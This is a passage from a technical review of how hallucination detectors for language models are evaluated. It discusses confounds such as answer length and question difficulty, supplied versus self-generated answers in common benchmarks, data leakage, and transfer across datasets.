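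For long texts, the definition of an error can make longer responses more likely to count as wrong. A RAGTruth response counts as wrong if it contains at least one unsupported passage. If every sentence had a 5 percent chance of containing one, regardless of the response's length, a response of 5 sentences would be wrong 23 percent of the time and one of 20 sentences 64 percent of the time. The actual error rate for Llama 2 13B rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth of the responses to 85 percent in the longest. RAGTruth also mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data, so length may partly indicate the type of task.

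The near-chance results within the five groups are consistent with the AUROC of 0.75, because responses in the same group have similar lengths and length can barely separate them. Grouping by length helps show what other scores contribute, but it is a poor test of how useful length is across the whole set.

A limit on output length can hide or create a link between length and correctness. In Agnimo and colleagues' test of long encyclopedic answers, 99.45 percent of the responses from Llama 2 13B reached the limit of 256 tokens, and token count had an AUROC of 0.50. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), 60.6 percent of a small model's solutions to school mathematics problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2 percent of the solutions that gave a readable answer were correct. Many of the apparent errors at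 the lower limit were therefore solutions that had been cut off, which a length count can detect easily. In an earlier test with the lower limit, length features alone had an AUROC of 0.687.

Across Agnimo and colleagues' four tasks and three models, token count scored between about chance and 0.87, with the highest score on the test about things that don't exist. How well length predicts errors evidently varies, so a tester has to measure it on the same answers as the detector.

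#### Detectors that follow length

Some detectors, such as sequence probability and AttentionScore, produce scores that rise with length because of how their formulas work. AttentionScore uses attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each position in the text when it processes any given position. It adds up the negative logarithm of the weight that each position gives to itself, so every extra token increases the total. Agnimo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between AttentionScore and token count, where 1 would mean that the two rank the responses identically.

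*The Illusion of Progress* reports that EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues suggest that EigenScore may mainly detect differences in length. A correlation can't establish that by itself, because a score that shares most of its variation with length can still predict correctness through the rest. Perplexity, for example, had a correlation of 0.84 with length on Llama, but its AUROC was 0.784, compared with 0.671 for the length of one answer.

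### The wording of the question

A predictor can also do well without seeing any answer. Seo and colleagues measure how well with what they call the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). Their aim is to separate two kinds of information in a model's hidden state: facts about the question, which any reader could work out, and facts about the model, such as whether it has the knowledge to answer. The procedure is as follows:

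1. Put a set of questions to the model under study, here Llama 3 8B, and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Give the same questions to a text encoder, a small model that computes an embedding of each one. Seo and colleagues use Sentence-BERT, which has 22.7 million parameters, a few thousandths of the number in Llama 3 8B.
3. Train a classifier to predict from the embeddings whether Llama answered correctly.
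4. Measure the classifier's AUROC on test questions. This is the AQE.
5. Train a classifier of the same design on Llama's own hidden states, recorded at the point where its answer begins, and subtract the AQE from its AUROC. The difference is the estimate of what the hidden states add.

The text encoder has no access to Llama and is too small to store many facts, so if it predicts Llama's errors, it must do so mostly from the kind of question. Seo and colleagues repeated the test with separate subject domains for training and testing, so that the classifier could not rely on the error rates of domains it had seen.

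| Questions | Text encoder | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

ParaRel contains short factual prompts from 31 domains, Mintaka contains more complex questions, and Explain contains requests to describe a subject. The version of Mintaka with new domains also leaves out yes-or-no and numerical questions.

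On ParaRel, a probe's AUROC of 0.888 is far above chance (0.5) but only 0.062 above the text encoder's 0.826. The text encoder does well because Llama's success rate is close to 0 or 1 in many of the domains, so recognising the domain is nearly enough to predict the result.

Some of these differences between domains reflect real gaps in the model's knowledge, but others come from flawed labels. One ParaRel prompt asks for the field in which Daniel Bernoulli worked, and the only accepted answer is physics, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A classifier trained on such labels can learn that the model tends to get questions about a person's field of work wrong, when the errors are actually in the labels.

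The type of question also helps predict whether an answer is correct. Llama answered 73 percent of Mintaka's yes-or-no questions correctly and 40 percent of its numerical ones, partly because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. A classifier that only recognised these two types would have an AUROC above 0.5.

#### Popularity

Another possible baseline is the popularity of a question's main subject. Models are trained on more text about well-known subjects, so they should make fewer mistakes about them. A tester could look up how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page and give less popular subjects a higher hallucination score. This requires neither the model's answer nor access to the model.

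Popularity is worth testing separately because a small text encoder probably can't distinguish famous names from obscure ones. A large model can, and its hidden states may reflect the difference. A probe could therefore beat the text encoder by detecting whether a name is familiar, without any information about whether the model has learned the particular fact. Comparing the probe with a popularity baseline would expose this. Popularity alone can't separate easy from hard questions about the same person, and it will tend to miss errors about famous subjects, such as common misconceptions.

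When a dataset supplies ready-made answers, a tester also needs a baseline that uses the wording of those answers, like the text-similarity control in *PARALLAX*.

### Whether the two contributions add up

Seo and colleagues assume that a probe's performance is approximately the sum of a part due to the question and a part due to the model. This can't be literally true of AUROC, because two useless sources of information would each score 0.5 and sum to a perfect 1. The assumption makes more sense if the model's part is defined as the AUROC with both kinds of information minus the AUROC with the question alone.

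Even in this form, the same signal can add very different amounts to the AUROC, depending on how well the question features predict correctness alone. Suppose a signal about the model's knowledge has an AUROC of 0.70 by itself and is independent of the question features among right answers and among wrong ones. Suppose also that all the scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the question features alone reach 0.80, the best combination reaches 0.839, a gain of 0.039. If they reach only 0.55, the best combination reaches 0.705, a gain of 0.155.

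On ParaRel, the probe's lead over the text encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13 when the domains were new. Seo and colleagues infer that the probe makes more use of information about the model when the question offers fewer shortcuts. But a lead over a weak baseline is easier to obtain than the same lead over a strong one, so the lead could have grown even if the probe used no more information about the model than before. On Mintaka the lead hardly changed, and on Explain it fell by more than half.

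The subtraction also has to assign information that the two sources share. If a model knows little history, for example, the fact that a question is about history is also evidence that the model lacks the answer. Seo and colleagues describe their method as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides a joint result among the factors that produced it. A full Shapley analysis would average each factor's contribution when it comes first and when it comes second. Seo and colleagues always put the question first, so their method attributes all the shared information to the question.

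The error can also go the other way. Sentence-BERT may miss signs of difficulty in a question that a larger model would detect. The text encoder's AUROC would then be too low, and the difference would partly reflect Llama's better reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge. The subtraction is therefore an unreliable measure of self-knowledge. It is much better for the practical purpose of measuring how far a probe outperforms a lightweight classifier that uses only the question.

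### Whether question difficulty is fair to use

Someone who only wants to predict errors could object that a detector may as well use the question. If a model gets most history questions wrong, a user asking about history should be warned, and it doesn't matter to that user whether the warning comes from the model's hidden states or from a list of risky subjects. On this view, the text encoder's 0.826 on ParaRel is a success for a detector that needs very little compute, not a flaw in the test.

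This objection is right as long as future questions resemble the labelled ones, but it is weaker when they don't. The text encoder's AUROC on ParaRel fell from 0.826 to 0.576 when the test questions came from new domains, because the error rate in one domain is a poor guide to the error rate in another. Some of the encoder's success also depended on incomplete labels, and that part was never useful because the encoder was predicting mistakes in the dataset.

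A detector that relies on a question's subject also makes predictable errors within familiar domains. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak in history but answers questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly. A classifier that has learned only that the model gets history questions wrong would flag those correct answers.

They also tested a score that should contain little information about the subject. They told the model to answer in one word and used the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this score's AUROC was 0.692 in familiar domains, far below the probe's. In new domains, its AUROC was 0.731, slightly above the probe's 0.703. A tester who looked only at familiar domains would have chosen the probe.

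Beating a question-only baseline on familiar questions doesn't guarantee that a detector will work in new domains. On Explain, the text encoder fell by 0.08 in new domains and the probe by 0.16, so the information that gave the probe its lead was also partly specific to the original domains. An operator who expects a steady mix of questions has good reason to use question features and the detector together, but both need to be tested on new subjects if the operator expects those.

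### Testing what a score adds

Comparing a detector's AUROC with a baseline's can mislead in both directions. A detector may have the higher AUROC only because it measures length or difficulty slightly better, or it may have the lower one and still contain information that the baseline lacks. A direct test asks how much the score improves a prediction that already uses the baseline:

1. Divide the questions into a training set and a test set, keeping all the answers to one question together.
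2. On the training set, fit a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, that predicts errors from the baseline features alone.
3. Fit a second classifier that uses the baseline features and the hallucination score.
4. Compute the AUROC of both on the test set. The difference is the score's added value.
5. Resample the test questions to obtain a confidence interval for the difference.

Kirin ran this kind of test on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times. The model had to decide whether statements followed from a set of facts and rules. A probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and the test used only responses in which the model had not stated an answer by then. The test set had 735 responses, 59 of them wrong. The table shows the results with two baselines.

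| Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

The question features included prompt length, the number of facts and rules, and the number of steps the proof needed. Adding these to the baseline cut the gain from the hidden states by about two-thirds, and the interval included zero, so the test couldn't establish whether the hidden states added anything. With only 59 wrong responses, a real gain of 0.05 would be hard to confirm.

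The question features included which of the three options was correct. Kirin included this feature because the hidden states contained that information, and a probe could have used it as a shortcut. It is a reasonable control in an experiment, but nobody could use it to predict errors on a new question, where the correct option is unknown. A practical baseline would have to leave it out and might be weaker.

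#### A fair chance for the baseline

In the first row of the table, the combined classifier has the same AUROC as the hidden states alone because of a fault in the method. Kirin combined thousands of numbers from the hidden states with a handful of baseline features, then compressed them all into a smaller set. This left the baseline features with almost no weight, as little as 0.011 percent in one test, so the classifier was effectively using only the hidden states. For the second row, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and added the baseline features afterward. If a combined classifier has the same AUROC as the hidden states alone, the same fault may be the cause.

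The first row therefore understates what the combination could have achieved, and the fall from 0.153 to 0.053 reflects the change of method as well as the better baseline. The result with the better baseline also depended on how the software broke ties, which affected which questions it grouped together during training. Over 31 random arrangements, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16.

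#### Comparisons within groups

A tester can avoid fitting a combined classifier by comparing answers with similar values of the baseline feature. To control for length, the tester groups answers of similar length and computes the detector's AUROC within each group. If the detector only tracks length, its AUROC should fall to about 0.5.

Agnimo and colleagues compared AUROC overall and within five length groups on RAGTruth. For Mistral 7B, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76 overall and between 0.64 and 0.75 within the groups, so most of its performance did not depend on length. For Llama 2 13B, it had an AUROC of 0.63 overall but was near or below chance within the groups, so its overall performance was largely due to length.

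Comparing overall AUROCs directly can also underrate a detector. On Llama 2 13B, AttentionScore had an overall AUROC of 0.69, below token count's 0.75. Within the length groups, however, its AUROC rose from 0.50 for the shortest responses to as much as 0.77 for longer ones, so it could improve on token count for long responses.

Length still varies somewhat within these groups, as Agnimo and colleagues point out, and the grouping doesn't show that length causes errors. Narrower groups would remove more of the variation but leave fewer wrong answers in each, making the estimates less precise.

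The strictest control for question difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. In Kirin's test, the probe ranked the two answers correctly in 74 percent of 73 such pairs (interval 64 to 83 percent), compared with 52 percent for the baseline with question features. So the probe captured information that question difficulty couldn't explain, although its gain across questions was uncertain.

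That information could have come from the visible text instead of the hidden states. A simple classifier that counted words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens of reasoning ranked 75 percent of the pairs correctly. Most of the wrong responses in such pairs reached their final answer sooner than the right ones, and the opening words may already have indicated this. A baseline built on the visible text can detect things that length and question features miss, so a hidden-state detector needs to beat it to support a claim about hidden states.

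#### Removing the baseline from the hidden states

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* describes another control, for probes that might only be measuring prompt length. The control is to fit a straight line that predicts each number in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtract the prediction. A probe trained on what remains can't use a linear relationship between the hidden state and prompt length.

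The subtraction removes only linear relationships with length. If the numbers in the hidden state rise with length up to a point and then level off, part of the effect will remain. The subtraction can also remove useful information. If long prompts describe harder programs, it will remove some of what the model computes about difficulty.

#### What belongs in the baseline

A baseline should include any information that takes little extra computation to obtain by the time the software has to use the score. Before the model answers, this is the question and perhaps the popularity of its subject. Afterward, it also includes the answer's length and text, the token probabilities and, if the software generates several answers anyway, how far they agree. In Kirin's experiments, the probe applied to the first part of the reasoning did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold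 once the baseline included agreement among several finished answers. The same probe might still be worth using in a system that has the computing budget for only one answer per question.

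## Test sets that give the answer away, and tests on new data

Baselines such as length and question wording expose only the shortcuts a tester thought to measure. A test set can contain others, especially when its right and wrong answers come from different writers.

A self-generated answer is one that the model under study wrote, while a supplied answer comes with the dataset. The tester adds the supplied answer to the question, runs the combined text through the model, and records the hidden states or token probabilities as if the model had written the answer. Supplied answers save a lot of work because they come with labels and the tester can reuse them for every detector and model.

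Suppose the right answer to the sotorasib question is "KRAS G12C", copied from a reference list, and a language model asked for a wrong answer wrote "Sotorasib targets the EGFR protein." If the whole dataset follows this pattern, a probe can learn to label full sentences wrong and short phrases right. It will do very well on the rest of that dataset, where the answers come from the same two sources, but be useless on answers that all come from one model and share one style.

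Supplied errors may also be easier to detect because the model's hidden states may reflect a conflict between the supplied answer and what the model learned. The model's own wrong answers are ones it found fairly probable, but it might never have given the supplied one. A probe that detects this conflict uses real information about truth, but users see only the errors the model makes itself, so the test still overstates how well the probe would protect them.

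Supplied answers make semantic entropy and EigenScore look worse, because these methods don't use them. If a test set pairs every question with one right and one wrong answer, both answers get the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5 however good the method is.

### Who wrote the answers in four common test sets

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions and their right answers from HotpotQA, an existing collection. They gave ChatGPT each question, its right answer and a relevant passage, and told it to write a plausible but incorrect answer. The wrong answer could be at most about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT wrote two versions in different ways and then picked the more plausible one.

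Some of the false answers match the style of the right ones, such as "Labour Party" where the right answer is "Conservative", but others don't. When asked which city contains two New York skyscrapers, for example, ChatGPT wrote a full sentence placing both in Albany. Li and colleagues built the collection to test whether language models recognise a false answer when they read one, and showed each model either the right or the wrong answer at random. Researchers later used it to test detectors of a model's own errors.

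Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA* that invite common misconceptions, along with true and false reference answers. They took the true answers mainly from Wikipedia and searched the internet for myths and conspiracy theories to use as false ones. For 437 of the questions, they first checked that GPT-3 didn't consistently answer correctly.

The same people wrote the true and false answers, so the styles should differ less than in HaluEval. But a true answer to a question based on a myth often has to deny something, for example that vampires are real, so a probe could learn to associate negation with truth. In Lin and colleagues' main test, the model writes its own answers and people judge them. A detector study that feeds the reference answers through a model is instead using answers the model didn't write.

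*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses that six models wrote from supplied documents. Two people marked the unsupported passages in each response. The tasks were answering questions, summarising news, and describing restaurants and similar businesses from structured data. The errors are natural, but only those six models can be tested on responses they wrote themselves. *LUMINA* (2025) covers one newer model, Llama 3 8B, by also testing on responses from it that other researchers had generated and annotated.

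Because the collection pools responses from six models, a score can partly predict errors if it reflects which model wrote each response. The two OpenAI models made errors in 14 percent of their responses, and the other four made errors in 58 percent. Based on the published counts, a rule that flags every response not written by an OpenAI model would have an AUROC of 0.70 on the full collection. The labels also record whether a response is faithful to its source rather than whether it is true.

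**HaluBench**, introduced in *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), contains about 15,000 answers from six sources. About two-thirds come from HaluEval and 6 percent from RAGTruth. The rest answer questions about finance, medicine and general texts. Half of these are the original answers, and GPT-4o subtly altered the other half to make them wrong. HaluBench's labels also concern faithfulness.

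Ravi and colleagues also trained a detector on altered answers of this kind. Its results suggest that a detector can learn how the wrong answers were made. They trained Llama 3 70B on 2,400 examples to judge whether an answer is faithful to a document. Its accuracy rose from 69 to 86 percent on one of the sources with altered answers and from 73 to 81 percent on the financial questions, which were not in its training data. On the natural errors from RAGTruth, its accuracy fell from 84 to 80 percent. Only 160 of those 900 answers were wrong, so accepting every answer would have been 82 percent accurate. Adding 2,000 more RAGTruth examples to the training data raised it to 86 percent.

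Removing one giveaway can introduce another. *HalluMix* (2025) uses a language model to expand one-word answers into sentences, which should reduce differences in format. But it creates hallucinated summaries by pairing a genuine summary with an unrelated document. The right and wrong summaries then have the same writers, but a detector can succeed just by checking whether the summary and document are on the same topic. Having the model under study write the answers avoids both problems, but someone then has to label them. *OpenHalDet* includes a shared pipeline for generating and labelling answers, so researchers who add a new detector don't have to build their own.

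### Twenty-two detectors on six datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and four of those methods on two datasets with 11 other models. They argue that a detector can succeed on four of the six datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, by using the wording of the supplied answers. They treat RAGTruth and HaluBench as free of this problem.

To measure the problem, they used a control that compares the words of a wrong answer with those of the reference answer, giving more weight to unusual words. The control has no access to the model. The table shows its AUROC on four of the datasets, alongside the AUROCs of four detectors that use hidden states.

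| Score | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

The most useful result comes from an extra experiment on HaluEval, in which DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Llama generated its own answers. We would expect this if the probe had mostly learned to tell ChatGPT's wrong answers from HotpotQA's right ones. But the new test also replaced errors that ChatGPT had invented with errors to which Llama assigned high probability, which may be harder to detect whatever their style. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't describe how they labelled the new answers or say how many there were, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from each cause.

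The control's 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the control uses the reference answer, which no detector has in ordinary use. A wrong answer must differ from the reference in some words, so comparing the two could separate right from wrong even if every answer had the same style. A better control would train a text classifier on the answers alone and test it on new questions. The classifier could do well only if the wrong answers had something recognisable in common.

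#### The results on RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and that none was significantly better than chance. Their own table lists 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM. PRISM's score could be due to chance if they tested on the 100 answers they set aside, but 0.78 is much too high for that, even with so few answers.

Activation variance is a probe on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, so it reflects the question more than the supplied answer. It may be detecting a type of document or task that often leads to errors. Whatever the reason, the claim that all methods fail on RAGTruth is wrong unless the figure in the table is a mistake.

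#### The results on HaluBench

One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's diagrams shows the control at about 0.50 on the two datasets they consider free of the problem. But the table gives 0.77 for one of the two, HaluBench, which is higher than the 0.69 for TruthfulQA, a dataset they consider affected. The control scores high on HaluBench because most of the answers there come from HaluEval, and most of the others are original answers or GPT-4o's altered versions of them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the HaluBench answers as freely generated, but Llama 3.3 70B wrote none of them, and it didn't write the RAGTruth responses either.

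The results for the other models also suggest that the probes on HaluBench do not measure what each model knows. DRIFT's AUROC was 0.896 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.900 on Qwen2.5 72B, which is about 18 times as large and presumably knows far more. A small model can compare a supplied answer with a supplied passage, or pick up the answer's style, about as well as a large one. On TruthfulQA, where the answers come without a passage, DRIFT's AUROCs were 0.590 and 0.808 respectively.

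DRIFT and SAPLMA did beat the control on HaluBench by 0.14, so they probably detect more than word overlap. This is evidence that they can judge someone else's answer, but it doesn't show that they can predict the model's own errors. The study's only result for self-generated answers is the 0.62.

Even the figures for a single method are uncertain. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main table, 0.91 in a table of checks and 0.64 in a table of transfer results. On the medical dataset, the corresponding figures are 0.55, 0.89 and 0.40. These differences are larger than most gaps between methods, so the study can't support a detailed ranking. Its warning about supplied answers is still sound, because it follows from how researchers built the datasets.

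### Near-perfect probes on HaluEval

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports a very different result. Linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.997 or 0.998 on HaluEval. Aiersilan gave the model the supplied passage and question, followed by a supplied answer, and trained a probe on the hidden state at the answer's last token.

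These probes labelled 97 to 98 percent of the answers correctly. In tests by Ravi and colleagues, GPT-4o was 87.9 percent accurate when given a passage, question and answer from the same collection. A 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to understand the passages better than GPT-4o does. The probes probably learned something in training about how Li and colleagues made the dataset, which GPT-4o had no chance to learn.

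Another of Aiersilan's scores suggests the same thing. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention at the last token of the answer, and needs no training. In the model's first layer, it reached an AUROC between 0.866 and 0.941. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has barely begun to combine words into meanings, so the score could instead reflect something simple, such as whether the answer ends in a full stop.

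The sampling methods in the same study, including EigenScore, scored between 0.425 and 0.541 across all datasets. Aiersilan attributes these scores to the paired answers and expects the methods to do better when the model writes its own answers. The gap between probes and sampling methods therefore doesn't show which would work better in practice.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 0.54 for SAPLMA on HaluEval is hard to reconcile with Aiersilan's 0.998 for the same kind of probe. The models differ, and the prompts may too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe a format that puts both the right and wrong answers in the prompt, while Aiersilan used one answer at a time. With both answers present, the last token may contain little information about which one the probe should judge. Neither study tests this explanation.

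### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A transfer test trains a detector on one dataset and tests it on another, so the detector can't benefit from a quirk of the first dataset unless the second shares it. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) first describes a shortcut in RAGTruth. Llama 2 7B made errors in 82 percent of the business descriptions in the test set and in about 34 percent of the answers to the other two tasks. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712. SAPLMA had 0.704 in the comparison the paper cites, and ReDeEP, then one of the best detectors, had 0.733.

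ReDeEP combines a measure of how much the model's attention draws on the supplied documents with a measure of how much its layers add from what it learned in training. Within single tasks, its AUROC was 0.64 for answering questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for business descriptions. Most of its overall performance therefore came from telling the tasks apart. The tasks are easy to tell apart from hidden states because the business data has a distinctive format, which a linear probe recognised perfectly.

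Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on answers to SQuAD questions. The table shows the AUROC with Llama 2 7B. The random forest combines many decision trees, and the logistic regression is a linear probe.

| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |

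All four fell almost to chance. A linear probe trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. But with the same settings, the probe reached only 0.56 to 0.60 when the training and test tasks were the same, so it had learned little that could transfer.

The shortcut may also explain why SAPLMA scored 0.46 on RAGTruth in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study and 0.749 here. They describe their sample as news and question answering. If they left out the business descriptions, a detector could not raise its score by recognising that task. SAPLMA's scores within single tasks, 0.55 to 0.60, are much closer to their 0.46.

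#### Settings that don't transfer

Methods with no trained probe can also fail to transfer if their settings were tuned on different data. ReDeEP's settings control which parts of the model it uses and how it weights them. On Dolly, another set of document-based answers, its AUROC with Llama 3 8B was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

In the other direction, the loss was small, from 0.754 on RAGTruth with its own settings to 0.723 with Dolly's. This may not show successful transfer, because the rule that flags every business description does nearly as well on RAGTruth, at least for Llama 2 7B. A detector that responds to the format of the business data can score well even if nothing useful carried over from Dolly.

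#### When transfer succeeds

A similar doubt applies to the best transfer result in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study. DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.725 when trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. Most of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, so the test was largely on more answers of the same kind. When DRIFT was trained on HaluBench and tested on HaluEval, its AUROC was 0.560.

In a more demanding test, Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen2.5 7B to find false names, dates and citations in its long answers, then applied them to medical and trivia answers from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen's own long answers, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.953 and a linear probe reached 0.902.

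Liang and Wang report that precision on the trivia answers improved by more than 270 percent, to at least 3.7 times the earlier value. Since precision can't exceed 1, the earlier value must have been 0.27 or lower. An improvement over such a low baseline is weak evidence of how well the probe ranks answers. Their results table also needs checking, because each probe's accuracy on the long answers matches its AUROC to four decimal places.

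Seo and colleagues' results are clearer evidence of partial transfer, because Llama 3 8B wrote the answers itself and the probe stayed well above chance in new subject domains. But the prompts had the same format in training and testing, which made the task easier than moving to a different dataset.

#### Reading a failed transfer

A detector can fail a transfer test even if it learned more than a shortcut. The two datasets may define an error differently. A probe trained on RAGTruth learns to find claims that the source documents don't support, so it may not flag a popular myth in TruthfulQA. The hidden states may also differ between long summaries and short answers in ways that make a linear probe less accurate, even if they contain the same information about errors. Training on several formats would help separate these explanations.

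A probe that has learned nothing useful can have an AUROC far below 0.5 on a new dataset. It still responds to some feature of the text, such as length, which may happen to give right answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. DRIFT trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 on HaluBench, so it ranked most pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. It scored only 0.437 on RAGTruth itself in the same table, so it had learned nothing useful there. Reversing the score would give 0.693 on HaluBench, but an operator would need labelled answers from the new dataset to know to reverse it.

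### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage means that information about the test answers reaches the detector during training or tuning. In the simplest case, the same question appears in both the training and test sets. This can happen if a researcher samples ten answers to each question and splits the answers at random. If the model always gets a question wrong, the probe trains on several of those wrong answers and can learn to label any answer to that question as wrong. Its AUROC on the test set will then be higher than in real use, where most questions will be new.

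The remedy is to split the data by question or source document. Niu and colleagues chose 450 inputs at random for their test set, 150 for each task, and kept all six models' responses to an input on the same side of the split. TruthfulQA also needs to be split by question because it has several similar true answers to each one. When the question is where Walt Disney's body is, one true answer gives the cemetery, another the city and a third the country. A random split of the answers could put one of these in the training set and another, with the same label, in the test set.

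When each question has one right and one wrong answer, leakage can lower the AUROC instead. If the right answer is in the training data and the wrong one is in the test set, a probe that has memorized the question will score the wrong answer as right too. Aiersilan split the pairs by label and doesn't mention keeping the two answers to a question together. Separating them could have lowered the probes' AUROC, so it can't by itself explain their near-perfect results on HaluEval.

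Aiersilan's own synthetic dataset has a more serious problem. It covers 78 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, with one true and one false statement for each. That makes 156 statements, but the dataset has 400, so the facts must recur. A random split will put most of them in both training and test data, and some statements may be exact copies. The probes' AUROC of 0.998 to 1.000 on this dataset could be partly due to memorization.

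Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study may have a similar problem. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, which would be 100 answers for HaluBench. But their 95 percent interval for DRIFT there, 0.889 to 0.938, is less than half as wide as 100 answers would normally give, and about right for all 500. They may have combined predictions from several splits, which would be harmless, or the test may have included answers from the training data.

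#### Choosing a layer on the test set

A researcher can also leak information by trying many versions of a detector on the test set and reporting the best. This is a risk with probes because a model has dozens of layers and nobody knows in advance which will work best. Aiersilan trained a probe on each of 33 sets of hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and reported the one with the highest AUROC, apparently measured on the test answers.

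The test part of each dataset had about 80 answers, 40 right and 40 wrong. With so few, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.065. If 33 useless probes had independent results, the best would score about 0.63 on average. But neighbouring layers contain similar information, so their results are correlated and the real effect is smaller. Aiersilan also averaged over three runs and estimates that using one fixed layer for each model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02. Choosing the best layer therefore can't account for an AUROC of 0.998, but it could easily determine which of two close competitors comes first.

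Researchers can avoid this problem by picking the layer on separate data or before seeing any data, just as they would when choosing among detectors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed DRIFT's four layers before seeing any results and used the same relative depths for all 12 models. For most of their detectors, Dubanowska and colleagues ran the transfer tests with the layer that had worked best on RAGTruth. They recommend tuning on one dataset and testing on another even for methods that need no training, because ReDeEP's settings had failed in the same way as a trained probe.

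## How detectors that use a model's own knowledge compare with the alternatives

An internal-knowledge detector uses only the model's own probabilities, samples, self-assessments or hidden states. The main alternatives are to search for evidence or have a stronger model check the answer. Several studies from 2026 tested many of these methods on the same data, and no method performed best in every comparison.

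### Rankings change with the task

Agnimo and colleagues computed their 46 scores for Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on four tasks: short questions about facts in Wikipedia, long encyclopedic answers, questions about things that don't exist, and the document-based responses in RAGTruth. These models are old, but they are among the six that generated the RAGTruth responses.

They ranked the scores by AUROC for each of the 12 combinations of task and model, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of scores that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

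When the model stayed the same and the task changed, tau averaged between 0.09 and 0.13, so two rankings agreed on only about 55 percent of pairs. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, tau averaged 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short questions, or agreement on about 85 percent of pairs. Tau was only 0.34 for RAGTruth and 0.30 for the task about things that don't exist. A tester can therefore learn something about short questions from a result on another model, but very little from a result on another task.

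Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Most scores on RAGTruth were close to chance, so their ranking is largely random.

On the short questions, every family of scores was better than chance on average. Token probabilities and methods that combine them with sampled answers did best. The weak results on RAGTruth are expected, because its labels record faithfulness to the document, and a model may be very confident about a true fact that the document doesn't mention. Which scores did best on RAGTruth also depended on the model. Asking the model to assess its own answer gave an AUROC of up to 0.67 for Llama 2 13B but was uninformative for the other two models.

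The worst scores were more consistent. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a hidden state is, was among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations. Agnimo and colleagues suggest this is because the model generated the wrong answers as well as the right ones, so the hidden states for wrong answers need not be unusual.

Sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and CocoaMSP were among the best scores and ranked the answers in similar orders, with correlations of at least 0.78. CocoaMSP adjusts sequence probability by how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. It and claim-conditioned probability did well more consistently across tasks than sequence probability, but both need an extra language model, and CocoaMSP also needs extra answers. An operator with access to token probabilities can reasonably start with sequence probability and use the others only if they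 do better on the operator's own questions.

### Sixteen detectors on the models' own answers

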